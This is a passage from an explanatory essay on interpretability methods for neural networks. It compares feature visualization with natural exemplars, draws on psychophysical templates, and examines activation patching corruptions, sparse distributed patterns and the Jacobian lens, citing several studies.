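The best argument for feature visualization is that optimization can separate the features that activate a unit from those that merely appear with them. Suppose a unit responds only to dogs' eyes. The natural images that activate it most will show whole dogs, because photographs rarely show a dog's eyes without the rest of its face. A nose wouldn't raise the activation, so activation maximization wouldn't favor adding one. Olah and colleagues made this argument in 2017. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* similarly describes searching only the training and test images as a needless restriction.

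This argument holds for an ideal search, but an image prior can add the nose back, because eyes without a nose look unnatural. The covering task directly tested whether visualizations help people find the important part of a photograph, and the visualizations had no significant advantage over natural exemplars. The task may have been too coarse to detect one, though. Each square was 90 pixels wide, enough to cover about a sixth of a photograph 224 pixels wide. It might hide a dog's eyes and nose together, so a person wouldn't need to know which of them the unit used. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the squares' fixed size and shape limited the test's precision.

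*From Activation to Intervention*, by Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), shows how serious this problem can be for natural exemplars. Two features in a vision network can be active on nearly the same parts of the same bird photographs, even though one responds to whether a pattern is present and the other to how dense it is. To tell such features apart, Gu and colleagues take a photograph's activations, weaken or strengthen one feature, and use a second network to turn the result back into an image. Comparing the reconstructions shows what the feature adds.

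They then gave GPT-5.6-Terra, an AI model, different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked it which of two new photographs activated the feature more. The two photographs in each pair had similar activations overall but differed strongly in the tested feature, so matching whole images was less useful than in the earlier experiments. The table gives the results for features of DINOv3, a network related to DINOv2.

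| Evidence about the feature | Bird photographs, correct (%) | ImageNet, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| strongly activating photographs | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| the same, with reconstructions | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| the same, with weakly activating photographs | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| all three | 74.8 | 76.2 |

For birds, the reconstructions added a little information that the photographs lacked, but for ImageNet, where categories usually differ more, they made the predictions slightly worse. Weakly activating photographs helped more in both collections. They provide a contrast that strongly activating photographs can't, though some of the benefit could come from elimination, as in Colin and colleagues' control. The results offer some support for using synthetic images to separate features that occur together. But the judge was an AI model, and unlike a feature visualization, a reconstruction starts from a real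 photograph and changes only one feature.

Supporters of feature visualization can also reply that it was never meant to be used alone. Olah and colleagues recommended combining it with other tools, and they used photographs to check their own guess about the dog-fur unit. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend always combining visualizations with photographs, and using visualizations to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis. But in Zimmermann and colleagues' covering task, five exemplar photographs and four visualizations together helped no more than nine of either kind. Each visualization replaced a photograph, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding visualizations to a full set of photographs would help.

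Visualizations may be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than these experiments can show. A participant had only a few seconds to compare two images, while a researcher might spend an hour on one unit, propose that it detects fur, and then test the idea on hundreds of photographs. The evidence for the hypothesis would then come from the photographs, so even a strange visualization can be useful if it leads to a test that the exemplars would not have suggested.

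### The standard for templates

Psychophysicists require a template to predict responses they did not use to estimate it. Any test of a visualization with photographs meets this requirement, because the search for a visualization doesn't use the unit's responses to photographs. Such a test is also harder than the ones most templates face. Varnet and colleagues, for example, tested their template on recordings with the same kind of noise as the recordings that produced it, whereas a visualization has to predict responses to a different kind of image from any that the search produced.

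Natural exemplars get an easier test because the test photographs, though new, usually come from the same extreme end of the unit's response range as the exemplars. The drop in accuracy with less extreme photographs suggests that this matters. A fairer comparison would use photographs from the whole range, as psychophysicists do when they test a template on every left-out trial, not just the clearest ones.

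A template also produces a number for each new stimulus, so researchers can compare its predictions with individual answers and with the observer's overall efficiency. With a visualization, a wrong answer could mean that the picture is misleading or that the participant misread it. According to Colin and colleagues, Zimmermann and others later replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look, and its scores correlated with people's. Applying the same rule every time makes pictures easier to compare, but a poor score could still result from the rule rather than the picture.

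Errors are also easier to interpret because a network with fixed weights normally has no internal noise to limit the predictions. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' study got 18% of trials wrong with visualizations, and these errors therefore reflect what the pictures left out or what people failed to see in them.

Visualizations do better on tests of whether they strongly activate the real system. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) used an image network to model human brain responses, then synthesized images to activate particular brain regions. The images reliably activated the intended regions when shown to people in a scanner. This successfully predicted new measurements, but only for the synthesized images. The mouse experiments showed that an image can strongly excite a neuron even when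 similarity to that image poorly predicts the neuron's response to other images.

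## What changes when the observer is a network that can be opened?

Researchers can run millions of trials on a network, calculate exact gradients and change internal parts to see what happens. This largely removes the measurement problems psychophysicists face, such as too few trials and inconsistent answers. Researchers still have to choose which inputs to average over and which part of the network to study, and either choice can change the result.

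### Trials, repetition and gradients

Larger inputs require more trials, which offsets part of a network's advantage over a human observer. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If a linear unit weighted them all equally and the researcher recorded only yes/no answers, bringing each weight to five standard errors above zero would take about 5.9 million trials, compared with 160,000 for a display of 64 by 64 pixels. A network can complete 5.9 million trials, but a person can't. A second-order analysis of the same unit would have about 11 billion distinct entries to estimate, so even a network would have too few trials if the researcher wanted more than a simple average.

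A network with fixed weights normally repeats its answers exactly, so researchers don't need repeated trials to measure internal noise. But the lack of noise can also make one error worse. The earlier observer with the template (2, 1) appeared to give the second pixel no weight when every pixel was either light or dark. If that observer had internal noise as strong as the external noise, the second pixel would sometimes change the answer, and the estimated weights would be in the ratio 2.5:1, close to the true 2:1. A network's label has no such noise, but the researcher can avoid the problem by recording a unit's activation instead.

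Exact gradients remove the random error in estimating a slope. They also make artificial noise unnecessary, because researchers can calculate the gradient at each of a thousand photographs and average the results without whitening. The average still depends on the choice of photographs, and opposite slopes still cancel, as they do in a classification image.

Unfamiliar inputs are a bigger problem with networks than with people. A person who sees only noise can report that nothing is there, but an image classifier has to assign every image to one of its categories. GoogLeNet assigned a million structured noise images to the same category.

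Researchers can also intervene inside a network, for example by setting a unit's activation to zero and measuring how the output changes. This directly tests whether the output depends on the unit, which psychophysicists can only infer. But the size of the change depends on the replacement value the researcher chooses. Suppose a unit's activation is between 9 and 11 for all ordinary inputs and the output is twice the activation. Setting the unit to zero lowers the output by about 20, although the output never varies by more than 4 across ordinary inputs. Replacing the activation with its average, 10, changes the output by at most 2.

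*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary replacement value for this reason and repeats its main experiments using average activations instead. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), one of the main risks of such interventions is that they create internal states that ordinary inputs never produce. Masked photographs had a similar problem, because the inputs themselves were unlike ordinary ones.

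### Which part of the network is the observer?

The observer in a psychophysical experiment is a person, but in a network it could be any one of thousands of neurons or any weighted combination of them. Many researchers now prefer combinations because a layer may represent more features than it has neurons, an arrangement called *superposition*. Under superposition, a single neuron responds to several unrelated things.

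Suppose an image of a dog produces the activations (1, 1) in two neurons and an image of a car produces (1, 0). The first neuron can't distinguish them. But if we describe every activation as an amount of the pattern (1, 1) plus an amount of the pattern (1, 0), the dog uses only the first pattern and the car uses only the second. Researchers who learn such patterns from data try to use only a few for each image, so they call the result a *sparse distributed representation*.

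*Local vs distributed representations* (2024) tested whether people find patterns of activation across a layer easier to understand than single neurons. The researchers chose 80 neurons from 43 layers of ResNet50. For each neuron, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and used a method called CRAFT to describe the layer's activations as sums of patterns with non-negative weights. They then selected the pattern that was strongest in the most photographs.

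In three experiments, 560 participants gave 15,720 responses. Each participant saw either neurons or patterns, completing nine practice trials and then 40 main trials. The trials had the same layout as those in Borowski and colleagues' experiments, with photographs as references. The second experiment made elimination harder by taking the weakly activating photographs from the same or related categories as the strongly activating ones. The third added feature visualizations to the photographs.

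People found the sparse patterns significantly easier to interpret than the neurons, especially in the deepest layers. The patterns also mattered more to the network's decisions, since setting one to zero lowered the score for the image's category more than setting a neuron to zero did. However, a pattern can involve many neurons, so the score may have dropped more because removing a pattern is a larger change.

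The human result is convincing evidence that the patterns are visually more consistent, which is what the task measured, but it doesn't show that people can predict a pattern's activation across ordinary photographs. The selection also gave the patterns an advantage, because each was only one part of what activated a neuron. If a neuron responds to dogs and cars, a clear picture of the dog pattern doesn't explain the neuron. To explain it, a researcher needs to know all of its patterns and how they combine.

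Learned patterns also depend on the procedure that learns them. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained three sparse autoencoders on the weights a language model uses to score possible next words, changing only the random seed. They compared the groups of related words that each autoencoder found for contrasts such as "bug" and "insect". Of the words that two autoencoders agreed on, the third found 72% to 75%, depending on the dictionary size. Neurons at least stay the same each time a researcher opens the network. The random-network baselines also showed that a readable pattern is not necessarily one the network learned.

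### Corrupting a sentence with noise or with other words

It is unclear what should replace pixel noise for language models. Their inputs are *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a token can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and a researcher can add Gaussian noise to those numbers. But the noisy list usually matches no token, so the model has never received anything like it.

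This matters for *activation patching*, a common way to find the parts of a model that produce an answer. The researcher runs the model three times:

1. on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", while saving the internal activations
2. on a corrupted version of the prompt, which should no longer lead to "Paris"
3. on the corrupted prompt again, but with one component's activation replaced by the saved one

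The researcher can corrupt the prompt by adding noise to the embeddings of "The Eiffel Tower" or by replacing the name with "The Colosseum". If the third run restores the answer "Paris", the component carries information that the answer depends on.

Meng and colleagues used noise in 2022 to argue that the language model GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-middle layers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested both noise and swapped names as corruptions on 145 pairs of prompts, restoring several adjacent layers at a time. With noise, the effect of restoring layers peaked clearly around layer 16. With swapped names, the peak was hardly visible, and it was two to five times lower across different numbers of restored layers.

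Zhang and Nanda found a similar disagreement in a smaller model, GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified which of the model's *attention heads*, the components that move information between positions in the text, take part in this task. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in 500 such prompts. When they used the probability of the right name as the measure, swapping revealed three of the four heads that stop the model from repeating "John", and noise revealed two. Noise also revealed one of the two heads that detect a repeated name, but swapping revealed neither.

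Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model in ways unrelated to the missing name. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer directed 58% of their attention to the right name. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with their roles reversed, but noise left the attention split between them, at 26% and 21%. Restoring the heads that suppress "John" brought back all of the model's preference for the right name after a swap, but only 49% after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping produced the sharper peak.

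The two methods could disagree even if noise disrupted nothing. Suppose one component represents whether the prompt names a landmark (L), another represents which city it is in (C), and the score for "Paris" is 2L + C. For the Eiffel Tower, L and C are both 1. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum changes only C, to −1, while idealized noise removes the information and sets both to 0.

| Component restored | Gain after swapping | Gain after noise |
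|---|---|---|
| landmark (L) | 0 | 2 |
| city (C) | 2 | 1 |

Adding noise makes the landmark component look more important, while swapping names hides it completely. Both results are correct, because swapping tests what distinguishes the two prompts and noise tests everything that depends on the name. The lower peak with swapped names may therefore be partly due to what the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum have in common.

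The choice of word to corrupt also matters. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John", almost every version of the method found all three answer-copying heads, most of which it had missed before. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) therefore advises testing a range of corrupted prompts. It also distinguishes two tests: restoring a component in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient, while corrupting it in a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Researchers need both tests when either of two cues is enough, as with the dog's ears and nose.

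Later work confirmed that the original result depended on its method. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated Meng and colleagues' analysis and found that the pattern was less stable than they had reported and absent for many individual facts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaced the noise with a constant chosen to harm the model's performance as little as possible. In GPT-2 XL, noise gave most components a small positive effect, whereas the constant gave a few components large effects and most almost none. Noise had produced the sharper result in Zhang and Nanda's comparison but the more diffuse one here, so sharpness is a poor guide to which corruption is better.

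Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a component's effect varies greatly from one input to another, even when the corruption method stays the same. Researchers often combine such effects to identify a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections that performs a task. They also found that small changes in the data or settings led to very different circuits.

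But different circuits can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five language models copy a token from earlier in a sequence, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. They extracted three circuits per model for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, 75 in total. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found in only one band also helped when tested on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

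To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models on a task with two rules that used different components, and the tests detected the difference. This makes their negative result more informative, although the tests could still have missed very small effects. A second task, subject-verb agreement, gave the same pattern. The extraction method apparently selected one of several routes that would each have worked, much as people looking through bubbles used whichever disc was visible.

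### Averaging gradients over text

The *Jacobian lens* avoids corrupting the input at all. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. At each position in a text, a language model keeps a list of numbers that every layer updates, and it uses the final version to score possible next tokens. Let h_ℓ,t be the list after layer ℓ at position t. The lens uses the matrix

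J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where t′ is the same position or a later one. Each entry shows how much a small change to one number in layer ℓ changes one number at the end. Gurnee and colleagues average over all pairs of positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, sampled from text like the model's training data. To interpret a new activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's own scoring weights, which gives a ranked list of tokens. Working backwards gives a direction for each token. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes each direction as a pattern of activity that raises the chance of Claude using that word later.

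The lens is close to reverse correlation in purpose, since both produce an average gradient, but the lens averages over real text instead of noise. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied an unrelated sentence while silently calculating 3² − 2, the lens returned "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the directions by intervening, which no psychophysicist can do with a template. They asked the model to think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and swapped the direction for the item it chose with the direction for another item. The new item entered the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. They also split fuller representations of the same concepts into a part built from a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

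These results show that the directions affect what the model reports. They don't show that the lens finds everything the model uses, because averaging can hide a strong effect. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, proved that the strength of a direction v in the lens is

‖J_ℓ v‖ = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c.

Here a is the average size of the direction's effect, ρ_τ is its consistency across later positions, and ρ_c is its consistency across texts. Both consistencies range from 0 to 1. A direction with an effect of 0.3 in every text has a strength of 0.3, while one whose effect is +1 in half of all texts and −1 in the other half has a strength of 0 because the effects cancel. The unit (x₁ − x₂)² had a blank classification image for the same reason.

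Gurnee and colleagues average across texts to separate a model's general tendency to say a word from the word's use in one text. This is a good reason to trust a word that appears in the lens more than one that appears in a single gradient. It also makes a word's absence from the lens weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept.

### Does the choice of text matter?

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses Stein's lemma to show that, for Gaussian activations, the lens, an average gradient, is also the best linear predictor of the model's later states. The average gradient itself doesn't require Gaussian inputs, but this interpretation of it does. Ostrow and colleagues object that the activations of language models are far from Gaussian, with a few extremely large values.

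For example, suppose h is a single number drawn from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the output is h³. The gradient is 3h², which averages 3 for any such distribution. The best-fitting straight line also has a slope of 3 if h is Gaussian, but its slope is 6 if h follows a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. The average gradient correctly describes the average effect of small changes in h, while the line better predicts the output. Yan and colleagues derived an exact formula for the difference between the average gradient and the line's slope. In the language model Qwen3-8B, they found that this difference shrank in layers closer to the output.

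Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of passages from 1 to 1,000 and found that ten were enough to outperform two earlier methods at finding words the model was known to need but hadn't written. Restricting the kind of text or leaving out some positions didn't meaningfully improve the results. But Yan and colleagues got better results by keeping only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest gradients, so how positions are weighted can matter.

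An average score for finding known words can hide changes in individual results. He et al. made separate lenses from English and Chinese text and applied them to the same activations for 80 prompts. For a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, the English lens returned "London" and the Chinese lens returned "伦敦" (Chinese for London). The table shows how often the two lenses' top tokens differed across four layers of Ministral-3-8B.

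| Lenses compared | Prompts with different top tokens |
|---|---|
| English and Chinese | 64–100% |
| two from different English texts | 1–8% |
| two from different Chinese texts | 2–10% |

The low rates in the last two rows show that the disagreement didn't come from using too few passages. In a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, increasing the number of passages from 100 to 300 also made little difference. Like Neri's experiment with four kinds of noise, this one changed what the researcher averaged over and kept the observer the same.

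The two lenses differed more in language than in meaning. At one layer of Qwen3.5-9B, their top tokens differed for 51% of prompts, but for 75% of prompts the same learned feature contributed most to both lenses' top scores. The lens may therefore identify the concept reliably but not the word. That matters because, according to He and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues took the lens's English words for a Chinese prompt as evidence that the model was computing in English. A lens made from Chinese text might have led to the opposite conclusion.

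Researchers can also average gradients over photographs. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, built Jacobian lenses for 45 models, using 256 Wikipedia passages for language models and 1,000 ImageNet photographs for image classifiers. In a classifier, each category gets a direction inside the network. With a rotation fitted on some category names, they used a language model's direction for another category, such as "elephant", to raise that category's score in a classifier trained without text.

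They also point out that a direction depends on how the network's internal numbers are scaled. If we multiply one internal number by 10 and divide the weights that use it by 10, every output and the predicted effect of any change to the input stay the same, but a lens direction of (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.1). Researchers can therefore compare predicted effects directly, but they must choose a scale to compare directions, much as they must limit the image in activation maximization.
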